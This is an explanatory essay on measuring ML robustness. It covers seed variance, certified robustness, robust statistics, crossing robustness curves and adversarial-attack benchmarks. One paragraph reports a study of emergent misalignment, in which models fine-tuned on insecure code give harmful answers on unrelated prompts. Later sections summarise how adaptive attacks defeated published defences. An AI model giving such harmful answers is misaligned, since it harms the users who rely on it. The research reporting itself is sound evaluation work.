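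D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from structural failure, in which a bad rule improves predictions on the training data. One skin-lesion classifier relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks helped predict the diagnosis in the training data, so more runs would probably have produced more classifiers that relied on ink. Runs may agree because they share the same fault, so their agreement is weak evidence of robustness.

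### Fifty copies of one classifier

D'Amour and colleagues tested their 50 ResNet-50 networks, which differed only in the seed, on photographs from ImageNet, ImageNet-C and ObjectNet. They also tested 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that had already trained on 300 million images. These copies shared that earlier training and differed only in their final training on ImageNet, including its initial weights. For ImageNet-C, they used corruptions at the highest of its five severity levels.

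| Test | ResNet-50: mean accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT: mean accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Test-set noise accounts for less than 1 percent of the variance in accuracy on pixelated images. The ImageNet validation set has 50,000 photographs, so at an accuracy of 19.7 percent the noise has a standard deviation of at most 0.18 points. If two research groups each trained one such network using the same method, their scores on pixelated images would differ by more than 3 points more than a third of the time, assuming the scores follow a bell curve.

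Pixelation is the extreme case, however. Accuracy on brightened images varied by only 0.3 points, and accuracy on ObjectNet by 0.2. The most variable corruption was pixelation for ResNet-50 but contrast for BiT, so researchers can't assume that a stress that gave stable scores for one network will do so for another. Scores on different corruptions were only weakly correlated, so much of the variation would probably cancel out in an average over the whole benchmark. A single run may be adequate for estimating that average but misleading about pixelation.

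An average can also hide changes in individual predictions. Two ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 51 percent of ObjectNet photographs and on 25 percent of ordinary photographs from the same classes. Zhuang and colleagues also found that accuracy on single classes varied much more between runs than overall accuracy did.

D'Amour and colleagues found no clear correlation between a network's ordinary accuracy and its accuracy under any of the corruptions. Picking the network with the best ordinary accuracy would therefore have been a poor way to find a robust one. But 50 runs are too few to reliably detect a correlation below about 0.3, and the spread in ordinary accuracy was only 0.1 points. If most of that spread is test-set noise, the measured correlation would be weak even if robustness depended entirely on a network's true ordinary accuracy.

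The same study includes medical examples, where smaller test sets make it harder to separate noise from real differences. Ten copies of a network that grades eye disease varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set. There were only 287 images from the new camera, against 3,712 in the standard set, but the variation was still larger than expected after accounting for the difference in size ($p=0.007$). Ten copies of a skin-condition classifier varied in accuracy on one skin type more than chance would suggest ($p=0.03$), but their large variation on another was consistent with sampling noise ($p=0.29$).

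### Lucky seeds

An experiment by Jordan suggests that little of the spread in ordinary accuracy between training runs is real. He trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 with identical settings and different seeds. They averaged 94.42 percent on the test set, and some exceeded 95 percent, a gain that researchers would normally take seriously. He then split the 10,000 test images into two halves. The quarter of the networks that did best on the first half scored only 0.02 points above average on the second, and the single best network on the first half was not above average on the second.

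To estimate how much the networks truly differed, Jordan measured how often each test image fooled them. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the share of runs that misclassify image $i$. If the errors on different images are independent, the variance of the test-set error across runs is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i).$$

Only images that some networks get right and others get wrong contribute to this sum. Jordan proves that subtracting the sum from the observed variance, then multiplying by $n/(n-1)$, gives an unbiased estimate of the variance in true error. On CIFAR-10, the formula for independent errors predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points and the observed value was 0.149, which leaves a standard deviation of only about 0.033 points for true differences between networks.

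For ordinary accuracy, then, one long training run of a standard network is usually a good guide to the others, but there are exceptions. Networks trained for only 4 passes through the data had a true standard deviation of 0.52 points. Jordan also fine-tuned two sizes of the language model BERT 1,000 times each to judge whether pairs of sentences mean the same thing. The true standard deviation was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger.

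The most important exception for robustness is a shift in the test data. Jordan trained 1,000 ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet and applied the same correction to five test sets.

| Test set | True standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 0.034 points |
| ImageNet-V2 (Recht and colleagues' new photographs) | 0.071 points |
| ObjectNet | 0.179 points |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons and other renditions) | 0.181 points |
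| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 0.257 points |

On the three sets furthest from the training data, the true spread was five to eight times as large as on the validation set. So a lucky seed can give a real advantage under one shift, but that advantage may not extend to others. Runs that did well on ImageNet-Sketch tended to do well on ImageNet-R, which also contains many sketch-like images, but the correlation explained only 14 percent of the variance. For every other pair of test sets, it explained less than 1 percent.

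These spreads are still small. Even on ImageNet-Sketch, about 95 percent of runs would fall within half a point of the average. If a new method improves accuracy on drawings by 5 points, one run of each method would be fairly convincing. The spread for pixelation in D'Amour and colleagues' study is nine times as large. Jordan's conclusion about ordinary accuracy therefore holds for some stresses but fails badly for others, and a researcher cannot tell from one run which kind of stress they are dealing with.

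### Certified robustness

The largest spread in this literature is in certified robustness, the share of test inputs for which a verifier proves that no perturbation up to a given size changes the prediction. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small residual networks to classify handwritten digits from MNIST and ten to detect frost in images of the surface of Mars, using a different seed for each network in a group. They ran a leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, on the same 100 test inputs for every network in a group, with a limit of five minutes per input.

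The MNIST networks averaged 99.47 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.057 points. At a perturbation size of 0.007, the verifier certified 54.3 percent of inputs on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. The highest and lowest certified percentages were 83 points apart. Someone who had trained only one network could have concluded that the method was highly robust or hardly robust at all, depending on which network it was.

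The table's last column gives the correlation between a network's result on the first 50 inputs and its result on the other 50. The column before it, calculated from the means, gives the largest standard deviation that the choice of 100 inputs could produce if all ten networks were equally robust and their results on different inputs were independent.

| Dataset | Perturbation size | Mean certified | Standard deviation | From input noise alone, at most | Correlation between halves |
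|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 | 3.9 | 0.99 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 | 5.0 | 0.99 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 | 4.2 | 0.97 |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 | 4.2 | 0.83 |
| Mars frost | 0.0005 | 67.5% | 4.9 | 4.7 | 0.42 |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 | 4.9 | 0.31 |
| Mars frost | 0.0007 | 55.8% | 6.3 | 5.0 | 0.46 |
| Mars frost | 0.0008 | 48.4% | 6.0 | 5.0 | 0.58 |
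| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 | 4.9 | 0.73 |

On MNIST the differences between networks are clearly real, because they are several times larger than input noise could produce and the networks that did well on one half of the inputs also did well on the other. The Mars result is much less clear, because for most perturbation sizes the spread is only slightly larger than 100 inputs could produce by chance. Le and Cao take the weaker correlations to mean that a seed that does well on these inputs may not do well on new data. A simpler explanation is that the Mars networks differ less, so noise accounts for more of the variation in their scores. With only ten networks, a measured correlation of 0.31 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8.

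Le and Cao emphasise that certified robustness on MNIST varied up to 500 times as much as accuracy. That ratio partly reflects their stopping rule. They stopped training each network once it reached 99.4 percent test accuracy, which forced the accuracies close together but did not restrict certified robustness. The 28.9 points are more informative on their own.

The spread also depends on the perturbation size. A share cannot vary much between networks when it is close to 0 or 100 percent for all of them, and on MNIST the spread was widest where the mean was near 50 percent. The mean also falls by 59 points between sizes 0.006 and 0.008, or about 30 points for each 0.001. If the networks differed by about a seventh in the size of perturbation they could tolerate, that alone would produce roughly the 28.9-point spread Le and Cao found. A seventh is still a real difference, but it sounds much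 less alarming than 28.9 points. This explanation doesn't fit the Mars networks, whose spread was largest at a mean of 39 percent.

Some of the spread could also come from differences in how easy the networks are to verify. The score counts only successful proofs, so a network loses credit when the verifier runs out of time on an input, even if no harmful perturbation exists. Running a strong attack on each unproved input would help, because a successful attack shows that the network is vulnerable there.

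Le and Cao compare their spreads with the improvements that 11 papers on certified robustness reported without confidence intervals. The largest improvement in each paper ranged from 2.0 to 9.9 points, less than the highest standard deviation on either dataset. Their conclusion that such improvements are likely to be unconvincing is too strong, because they trained their own networks in the ordinary way, while the papers they surveyed propose methods for making networks more robust or easier to certify, often with different architectures and data. The spread for those methods could be much smaller. The standard deviation of 11.8 points on Mars is also the highest of six, and with ten networks its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 8 to 22. It is still fair to criticize the 11 papers for giving readers no way to rule out a lucky run.

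If a company plans to sell one particular network, the certificates proved for that network remain valid however badly networks trained from other seeds perform. Le and Cao object to choosing the best seed after verification, and such a choice would be worthless as evidence about a training method. It can still work as a way to find a good network, provided the company then checks its choice on fresh inputs. The correlations on MNIST suggest that the best network there would have remained one of the best on such inputs.

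### When more data makes one run less reliable

Zhan and colleagues found that variation between runs sometimes grows before it shrinks as the training set gets larger. They trained small networks to predict a number and a measure of uncertainty, using six datasets and nine training sizes from 10 to 2,000 points. They repeated each experiment 50 times and scored the predictions with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares a whole predicted distribution with the observed value. Lower scores are better.

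When a single network predicted both the mean and the variance of demand for rental bicycles in Seoul, the standard deviation of its score rose from 0.13 with 10 training points to 0.48 with 100, then fell to 0.02 with 500. At 100 points, a randomly chosen run had only a 5.9 percent chance of landing within 10 percent of the average, which corresponds to 3 of the 50 runs. The paper gives the typical error of a single run at that size as 94 percent of the mean, but the mean of 0.95 and standard deviation of 0.48 in its own table imply about 50 percent, which would still make a single run nearly useless.

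This is one of the worst results among many combinations of dataset, method and training size, so it isn't typical. Networks that used dropout to estimate uncertainty varied much less on the same data. Each repetition also drew a new training set, so the spread reflects chance differences in the data as well as the seed. A team that varied only the seed might see less variation, but would miss part of the uncertainty about how the method performs on new data.

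Zhan and colleagues trace the peak partly to the training objective. For a predicted mean $\mu$, a predicted variance $\sigma^2$ and an observed value $y$, the loss on one example is

$$L = \tfrac12\log\sigma^2 + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial\mu} = -\frac{y-\mu}{\sigma^2}.$$

A network that makes a poor prediction can reduce its loss by predicting a large variance. This shrinks the gradient that would have corrected the mean, so the network may keep making the poor prediction. A few such runs are enough to greatly increase the variance across runs. Switching to an objective that weakens this effect made the variance across runs fall much more smoothly with training size. Training for longer, or choosing the best of five or ten runs by validation score, helped less.

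The peak did not appear on the dataset that Zhan and colleagues generated themselves, where the standard deviation for the same kind of network fell steadily from 0.11 with 10 points to 0.02 with 100. A team that had studied only this dataset would have concluded that one run always becomes more reliable as data increase. Zhan and colleagues attribute the difference to the structure of real-world data, but the way they group the datasets makes this hard to judge. They count Make Regression as real although a software library generated it, and it has no peak at intermediate sizes either. Kin8nm, which they also count as real, comes from a simulated robot arm and does have a peak. Artificial data can evidently reproduce the problem if they are complicated enough.

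### Language models

For a language model, "seed" can mean either the training seed, which fixes the randomness in training the model, or the sampling seed, which fixes the randomness in sampling its answers once it is trained. Changing the sampling seed shows how much one model's answers vary, but not what another training run would have produced.

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) studied sampling seeds by running nine models 20 times each on mathematics tests. One of these was AIME'24, which has 30 competition questions, each worth 3.3 points. They describe standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across their tests, although none for AIME'24 in their main results table exceeds 8.9. Hardware also affected results, with the same model's score differing by up to 8 points between computing clusters.

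Several published improvements disappeared in repeated tests. The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 percent from reinforcement learning on some mathematics tests. Over ten sampling seeds, Open-RS1 averaged 28.9 percent on AIME'24, and the model it started from averaged 28.7. Each of these models came from one training run, so repeated sampling can show that a released model is no better than the one it started from, but not that the training method never helps.

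Repeated sampling also doesn't reduce the noise that comes from the choice of questions. At an accuracy of 28.7 percent, the total evaluation noise on 30 questions has a standard deviation of about 8.3 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 4.8 points from sampling alone for the starting model, which leaves about 6.7 points from the choice of questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that sampling noise is typically larger than question noise when researchers compare two models on the same questions. The results are compatible because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, so much of the question noise cancels.

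The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) notes that the outputs of larger models can vary even at a temperature of zero, where a model always picks its most probable next word. It also warns that on a 30-question test, the average of five runs may differ noticeably from the average of another five.

Studies of training seeds are rarer because they require more training. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned language models to reason in Greek. They spent weeks interpreting small differences between training recipes and built five more datasets to improve the results. Then they repeated one recipe with three seeds and had each model always choose its most probable next word. On a 1,000-question test, the models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had measured.

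The second model's low score came mostly from leaving out the requested answer format, which it did on 41 percent of questions, against 10 and 3 percent for the others. Its score on logic questions fell by about 20 points. Three runs can't establish how common such failures are. The standard deviation in accuracy across the runs was 4.4 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 2 to 28. But all three models almost always reasoned in Greek, so a single run would have been enough to show the language of the reasoning, though not to estimate accuracy well.

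Changing the random seed can also change the result of a behavioural test. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, begins to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and on secure code, with two seeds each, and compared the results on 240 prompts. Two models showed a statistically significant effect with both seeds, and three showed it with only one seed. For those three, a study with a single run could have reported either a significant effect or no significant effect.

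Those three disagreements arise partly from the significance threshold. For Llama-3.1-70B, insecure code lowered the alignment score, which runs from 0 to 10, by 0.99 points with one seed and 2.06 with the other, and only the second drop was significant. In all three models, the effect went in the same direction with both seeds. Two seeds are too few to show whether the size of the effect really differs between runs or the test is imprecise.

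Few researchers can afford to repeat pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns from a large body of text. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 pre-training runs to an existing family of models, bringing it to ten seeds at each of five sizes. Fine-tuning the same pre-trained model many times does not capture the variation that comes from pre-training. D'Amour and colleagues pre-trained BERT five times, fine-tuned each copy 20 times, and found that both stages affected how much the models relied on gender stereotypes.

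## How the choice of stress decides the result

Repeated training runs can give a reliable score for a method under one stress, but another method might score higher under a different stress, or under the same stress at a different strength. A statistical example from 1960 shows in a few lines of algebra how easily this happens.

### A ranking that reverses

The statistician John Tukey studied how well standard estimates perform when a few measurements are much noisier than the rest. In his model, the contaminated normal, most observations come from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and a share $e$ comes from a normal distribution with the same centre and standard deviation 3. Suppose a researcher uses this model to compare the mean and the median as estimates of the centre.

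The variance of both estimates shrinks in proportion to the sample size, so it is convenient to multiply it by the sample size and compare the results. For the mean, this gives the variance of a single observation:

$$V_{\text{mean}} = (1-e)\cdot 1 + e\cdot 9 = 1+8e .$$

In large samples, the median's variance depends on how densely the observations cluster at the centre. If the density there is $f(0)$, the variance per observation is $1/(4f(0)^2)$. The wide distribution is only a third as high at the centre as the narrow one, so $f(0)=(1-e+e/3)/\sqrt{2\pi}$ and

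$$V_{\text{median}} = \frac{\pi/2}{(1-2e/3)^2} .$$

If the wide distribution has ten times the standard deviation instead of three, the same steps give $1+99e$ for the mean and $(\pi/2)/(1-0.9e)^2$ for the median.

| Share of noisy observations | Mean (3 times the standard deviation) | Median (3 times) | Mean (10 times) | Median (10 times) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.57 | 1.00 | 1.57 |
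| 1% | 1.08 | 1.59 | 1.99 | 1.60 |
| 5% | 1.40 | 1.68 | 5.95 | 1.72 |
| 10% | 1.80 | 1.80 | 10.90 | 1.90 |
| 20% | 2.60 | 2.09 | 20.80 | 2.34 |

On clean data, the median needs 57 percent more observations than the mean for the same precision. When 20 percent of the observations have three times the standard deviation of the rest, the mean needs 24 percent more than the median. The median becomes more precise than the mean when the contaminated share is just over 10 percent, or about 0.6 percent if the contaminated observations have ten times the standard deviation. At three times the standard deviation, a researcher who tests 5 percent contamination will therefore find that the mean is better, while one who tests 20 percent will find that the median is. Both results are correct, and simulating more samples would not lead either researcher to the other's result.

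Real data can fall on either side of the point where the mean stops being the better estimator. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, collected reports on the quality of scientific, medical and industrial data and concluded that 5 to 10 percent of values are typically wrong. At that rate, the mean does slightly better if the bad values are three times as variable as the good ones and much worse if they are ten times as variable. Stephen Stigler later used historical measurements to examine whether real errors resemble either mixture.

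Hampel puts the mean behind the median at 10 percent contamination, but the formulas give a near tie, with variances of 1.800 for the mean and 1.803 for the median. More usefully, he points out that a third estimator beats both. A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest 6 percent of values before averaging, has a variance within about 5 percent of the best achievable at every contamination level up to 10 percent. Whether the mean or the median does better depends on the contamination level, and someone who compared only those two would miss the better choice.

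For estimates of spread, the reversal needs far less contamination. On perfectly normal data, the average absolute deviation from the mean is only 88 percent as efficient as the standard deviation. *John Tukey and Robustness* (Kafadar, 2003) reports that Tukey thought this order reversed once a fraction 0.018 of the observations had three times the spread of the rest, and that Peter Huber later corrected the figure to 0.0018, or about 2 observations in 1,000. When 5 percent of the observations are contaminated in this way, the average deviation is twice as efficient as the standard deviation. *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics* (Huber, 2002) credits Tukey with recognising that standard procedures can be extremely sensitive to departures from their assumptions that look negligible.

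Testing under more conditions helps, but someone still has to choose the conditions. In 1970 and 1971, Tukey, Huber and others at Princeton compared some 68 estimators of the centre under about 40 combinations of error distribution and sample size. Tukey thought one moderately heavy-tailed distribution was too close to the normal to include, and Huber had to persuade him to include it. A few months later, a senior statistician told Huber that the same distribution was too heavy-tailed to be of practical interest.

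### Floors, ceilings and crossing curves

Suppose that each test input has a breaking point, the level of stress above which a system gets the input wrong. For system A, the breaking points follow a bell curve with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. For system B, the mean is 11 and the standard deviation is also 2. For system C, the mean is 11 and the standard deviation is 6.

| Stress | A: accuracy | B: accuracy | C: accuracy |
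|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.87% | 99.98% | 87.8% |
| 10 | 50.0% | 69.1% | 56.6% |
| 16 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 20.2% |

On average, B withstands one more unit of stress than A. With 1,000 test inputs, B gets about 1 more right than A at a stress of 4, 191 more at a stress of 10 and 5 more at a stress of 16. The two systems look alike at the weak stress because both get almost every input right (a ceiling effect), and at the strong stress because both get almost every input wrong (a floor effect). A tie at either end is therefore poor evidence that two systems are equally robust. The same effects explain why certified robustness on MNIST varied most between seeds when its mean was near 50 percent.

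System C is 12 points worse than A at a stress of 4, but 7 points better at 10 and 20 points better at 16. Their curves cross at a stress $s$ of 9.5, where $(10-s)/2=(11-s)/6$. If the breaking points of two systems follow bell curves with different spreads, their accuracy curves always cross once, although the crossing may lie at a strength that nobody cares about. To show that one system is more robust than another in general, a researcher would have to show that its curve is higher over the whole range of strengths in the claim. A test at one strength gives only one point on each curve. The rest of the curve could have almost any shape, except that worst-case accuracy can't rise as the permitted perturbation grows.

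Göpfert (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed reporting the whole curve for this reason. For a classifier $f$, a distance $d$ and a perturbation size $\varepsilon$, the curve is

$$R(\varepsilon)=\mathbb{P}\big[\text{some } x' \text{ with } d(x,x')\le\varepsilon \text{ has } f(x')\neq y\big],$$

the share of inputs that some perturbation up to size $\varepsilon$ can turn into errors. It is also the share of inputs whose breaking point is at most $\varepsilon$.

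Crossings also occur in real classifiers. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) reports the errors of small networks on CIFAR-10 at three perturbation sizes. Colour values in these images run from 0 to 255, so a perturbation size of 8/255 allows each value to change by up to 8. The table gives the results for one network trained normally, one trained on adversarial examples, and one trained to minimise a provable bound on its worst-case loss.

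| Perturbation size | Ordinary training: error | Adversarial training: error | Provable bound: error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 60% | 38% | 43% |
| 4/255 | 99% | 68% | 57% |
| 8/255 | 100% | 92% | 73% |

The adversarially trained network is 5 points better than the network trained with a provable bound at the smallest perturbation size and 19 points worse at the largest. The ordinary network has reached the floor by 4/255, so the two larger sizes would be almost useless for comparing ordinary networks. Each column comes from a single network, and the networks were trained against different threats, so the table is weak evidence about which training method is better. But it is good evidence that the ranking of these networks depends on the perturbation size, because the gaps are far larger than the sampling noise of a 10,000-image test set.

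Risse and colleagues also prove that testing at a few well-chosen perturbation sizes does not solve the problem in general. For any two lists of sizes with no size in common, one can construct data and two classifiers such that the first classifier is better than the second at every size on one list and worse at every size on the other. The construction is artificial, but it shows that a ranking found at a few sizes is not guaranteed to hold at the sizes between them. Of 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 gave results for only one size, and 5 examined the full range.

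When a test uses a single perturbation size, developers can also tune their networks to that size. On two datasets, Risse and colleagues found that a network's error curve changed slope near the perturbation size it had been trained to resist. They suggest that training may have moved the decision boundary just beyond that distance from many inputs. Such a network would do well at the standard test size but much worse at slightly larger sizes.

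### How a useless method came out ahead

In *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies*, Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2022) deliberately made a method with no real advantage look better than its competitors. They invented a prediction method called AINET, based on the elastic net, a common form of regression that shrinks coefficients to prevent overfitting. AINET adjusts the amount of shrinkage according to each variable's importance in a random forest. They had no reason to expect any gain from this adjustment on their data, although the idea sounds sensible.

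The simulation followed a detailed protocol registered in advance. The task was to predict a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient has a disease. The simulation varied four factors: the sample size (100 to 5,000), the baseline frequency of the outcome (1 to 10 percent), the correlation between variables (0 to 0.95), and the events per variable, which is the number of positive cases divided by the number of predictors (0.5 to 20). Removing unreasonable combinations left 128 scenarios, each repeated 2,000 times with 10,000 test cases per repetition. The main measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), where lower is better.

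AINET performed almost identically to the elastic net in all the scenarios. Ordinary logistic regression did better than AINET in most of them, as expected, since the simulated data followed a logistic model. AINET beat logistic regression mainly when samples were small and there were few events per variable. A random forest did better than AINET in some scenarios and worse in others, and the adaptive elastic net did worse in almost all of them.

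Pawel and colleagues then changed the simulated data by adding a non-linear effect and settings in which only a few variables influenced the outcome. AINET now outperformed logistic regression when few variables mattered, the effect was non-linear and there were few events per variable. It still had little or no advantage over the elastic net, so they dropped the elastic net from the comparison. AINET was also no better than its remaining rivals in some conditions, and they left those out by reporting only the results with few events per variable.

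AINET's apparent gain was at most about 0.03 on the Brier score, judging by the scale of the plots. That would be large for a rare outcome. If 5 percent of patients have a disease, predicting a 5 percent risk for everybody gives a score of only 0.0475. But the elastic net would have shown nearly the same gain, because AINET's advantage came from shrinking coefficients in conditions where shrinkage helps, and almost none of it came from the new part of the method.

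The protocol called for 2,000 repetitions to keep the standard error of the average Brier score at or below 0.0001. More repetitions would not have exposed the problem, because they reduce random error but do not correct for selective comparison. With four competitors and four levels of events per variable, a researcher who can report any non-empty selection of each can produce 15 × 15 = 225 different reports of the same honest simulation, even before changing the data.

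All three choices could be plausibly excused. For example, Pawel and colleagues note that one could defend the missing conditions by saying that journals want concise papers. A preregistered protocol would have made the changes visible. The demonstration shows that a few such choices can reverse a conclusion, but not how often researchers make them. Pawel and colleagues think deliberate manipulation is far from the norm and worry more about people who make the same choices without noticing.

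Computers can also make such choices automatically. *Evolutionary Adversarial Dataset Generation Uncovers Issues in XGBoost* (2026) describes earlier programs that evolve datasets to favour a particular learning algorithm or to bring out differences between classifiers. The resulting datasets can show where a method does unusually well or badly, provided researchers disclose the search. If they present one of them as typical, the comparison has the same fault as AINET's.

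### Random stresses and searched stresses

Researchers test average-case claims by drawing stresses at random and worst-case claims by searching for the most harmful stress. The two methods can give opposite results for the same input. Suppose a point in the invented team's 10-dimensional data lies half the permitted perturbation length from the boundary. About 6 percent of random perturbations of the full permitted length would carry it across. A random test would therefore record about 94 percent accuracy on this point, while a search would find a perturbation that makes the classifier fail.

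Random draws are also a slow way to find rare failures. If one in a million of the permitted perturbations causes an error, 100,000 draws will find one less than 10 percent of the time. A search guided by the system's earlier responses can often find an error in far fewer attempts.

An unsuccessful search doesn't show that there is nothing to find, however. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, explain that attacks and proofs bound the true worst-case accuracy from opposite sides:

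$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true worst-case accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under any attack}.$$

If a verifier proves that 40 percent of inputs are safe and the strongest known attack leaves 66 percent correct, the true share that withstands attack could be anywhere between the two. An inadequate search for attacks can only make a system look better than it is, whereas too few random samples can also make it look worse. The people who run the search often hope to find no failures.

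A pass is stronger evidence of robustness when the search is better at finding failures. If robust systems always pass, they are twice as likely to pass as fragile ones when the search would expose half of all fragile systems, and ten times as likely when it would expose 90 percent of them. Gaussian noise of a given strength is the same for every classifier, but a search that works well on one classifier may find no failures in another that is just as fragile.

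### Defences that passed their own tests

Most searches for harmful image perturbations follow the gradient, the direction of change that increases the model's loss fastest. Some defences make the gradient useless for this search, whether or not their designers intend it. The search then fails, and accuracy under attack stays high even though harmful perturbations exist.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. The papers claimed that the defences withstood an adversary with full knowledge of the model, but offered no formal proof. Seven of the nine relied on gradients that were no use in searching for perturbations that fool the model. Searches that did not depend on those gradients defeated six of the seven completely and one in part. Accuracy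 fell to 5 percent or less for five of the seven. The searches stayed within the perturbation limits set in the original papers, so the original tests had been too weak to support the papers' claims.

One of the other two defences, adversarial training as proposed by Mądry and colleagues, kept 47 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, and Athalye and colleagues found nothing that invalidated the original claims. Some of the published tests therefore held up, but a reader in 2018 could not have told from the reported accuracies which ones would.

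The same paper lists five warning signs of an inadequate search. One is that random sampling finds errors where a guided search finds none. Another is that a search with no limit on the size of the perturbation still finds no errors for some inputs. Researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list does not cover every case and cannot be a conclusive test. A warning sign is strong evidence that the search was inadequate, but finding none is much weaker evidence that it was good enough.

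Researchers responded by designing the search around each defence, which they call adaptive evaluation. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report that the share of defences evaluated this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They re-examined 13 recent defences from leading conferences, almost all of which their designers had already tested adaptively. All 13 were substantially less accurate under attack than their designers had claimed, and most were no better than an undefended or baseline model.

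Tramèr and colleagues picked those 13 defences to illustrate different ideas, so they were not a random sample. If they had been, the result would mean, with 95 percent confidence, that at least 79 percent of such defences had overstated results. Still, Tramèr and colleagues did not pick the defences for having failed, and 13 out of 13 is hard to explain if the designers' own tests were usually adequate. They add that the underlying techniques may have some merit. Refuting a defence's evaluation removes the evidence in its favour but does not show that no version of it could work.

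These results also show why readers can't rely on the word "adaptive" in a paper. Many designers had reused a search that someone else had adapted to an earlier defence. Readers need to know what the testers tried, how much effort they spent and whether anyone without a stake in the defence has tried to break it since. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) says that other researchers quickly show most papers proposing defences to be incorrect. A new defence that only its designers have tested will therefore probably fail when others test it.

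### The case for a fixed benchmark

If every team designs its own stress test, nobody can compare the results. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) addressed this with AutoAttack, a standard set of four searches with no adjustable settings. They ran it on more than 50 published models. In all but one case, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original paper had reported, often by more than 10 percent.

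AutoAttack counts an input as an error if any of its four searches succeeds on it. Averaging accuracy over the four would be misleading. If three searches leave a model 90 percent accurate and the fourth leaves it 10 percent accurate, the average is 70 percent, but an adversary would use the fourth. Accuracy under the combined searches can also be lower than under any one of them. Two searches that each leave a model 50 percent accurate could together leave it with no correct answers, if they succeed on different inputs.

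RobustBench, the public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues built around AutoAttack, applies the same search at the same perturbation size to every model on a dataset, independently of the model's designers. This removes the designers' freedom to choose the stress, which made AINET look good. If a new method is no more robust than an old one, it wins half the time on a stress that someone else fixed in advance, but a team that can choose among ten independent stresses afterwards will almost always find one on which it wins.

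To keep its scores reliable, RobustBench excludes models that have zero gradients, use randomness when classifying, or solve an optimisation problem for each input, because no standard search works well on all of them. Croce and colleagues accept that this could bias the leaderboard, but they preferred a reliable test of some defences to an open one that might greatly overstate robustness. A high rank therefore means that a model did well among those the standard search can handle, and the benchmark does not test the rest.

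A fixed test stops researchers from choosing a stress that suits their method, but they can still tune the method to that test. RobustBench therefore invites outsiders to attack the listed models in other ways, and it shows the lowest accuracy anyone has found beside the standard score. For the top three CIFAR-10 models in the 2020 paper's published ranking, which includes entries from as late as 2021, the two figures differed by no more than 0.06 points. This small gap is only partly reassuring, because the lower figures came from the model designers' own evaluations, which combined AutoAttack with one related search, so the two tests were far from independent.

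The strength of a fixed test is also a choice. RobustBench uses a perturbation size of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 because researchers had settled on it as a size that should not change the correct label. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) criticises this size as unrealistically strong, because even simple detectors can recognise almost all the altered images. A wrong answer at this size is still an error if the label should stay the same, but an attacker may not be able to exploit it unnoticed. Rankings can change between 1/255 and 8/255, so a leaderboard would be more informative if it fixed several sizes in advance and reported results for all of them.

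### Adversarial evaluation in 2025 and 2026

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes AutoAttack as still RobustBench's standard tool for testing image classifiers, and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that scores remain sensitive to how researchers configure and implement an attack. Newer benchmarks vary the stress much more widely. MultiRobustBench, which *Auto-ART* (2026) summarises, tested 16 models against 9 attacks at 20 strengths each. In the worst case across attacks, robustness fell below the accuracy of random guessing. This is possible because a random guess is sometimes right whatever the adversary does, while an adversary who can choose among nine attacks may find one that works for nearly every image.

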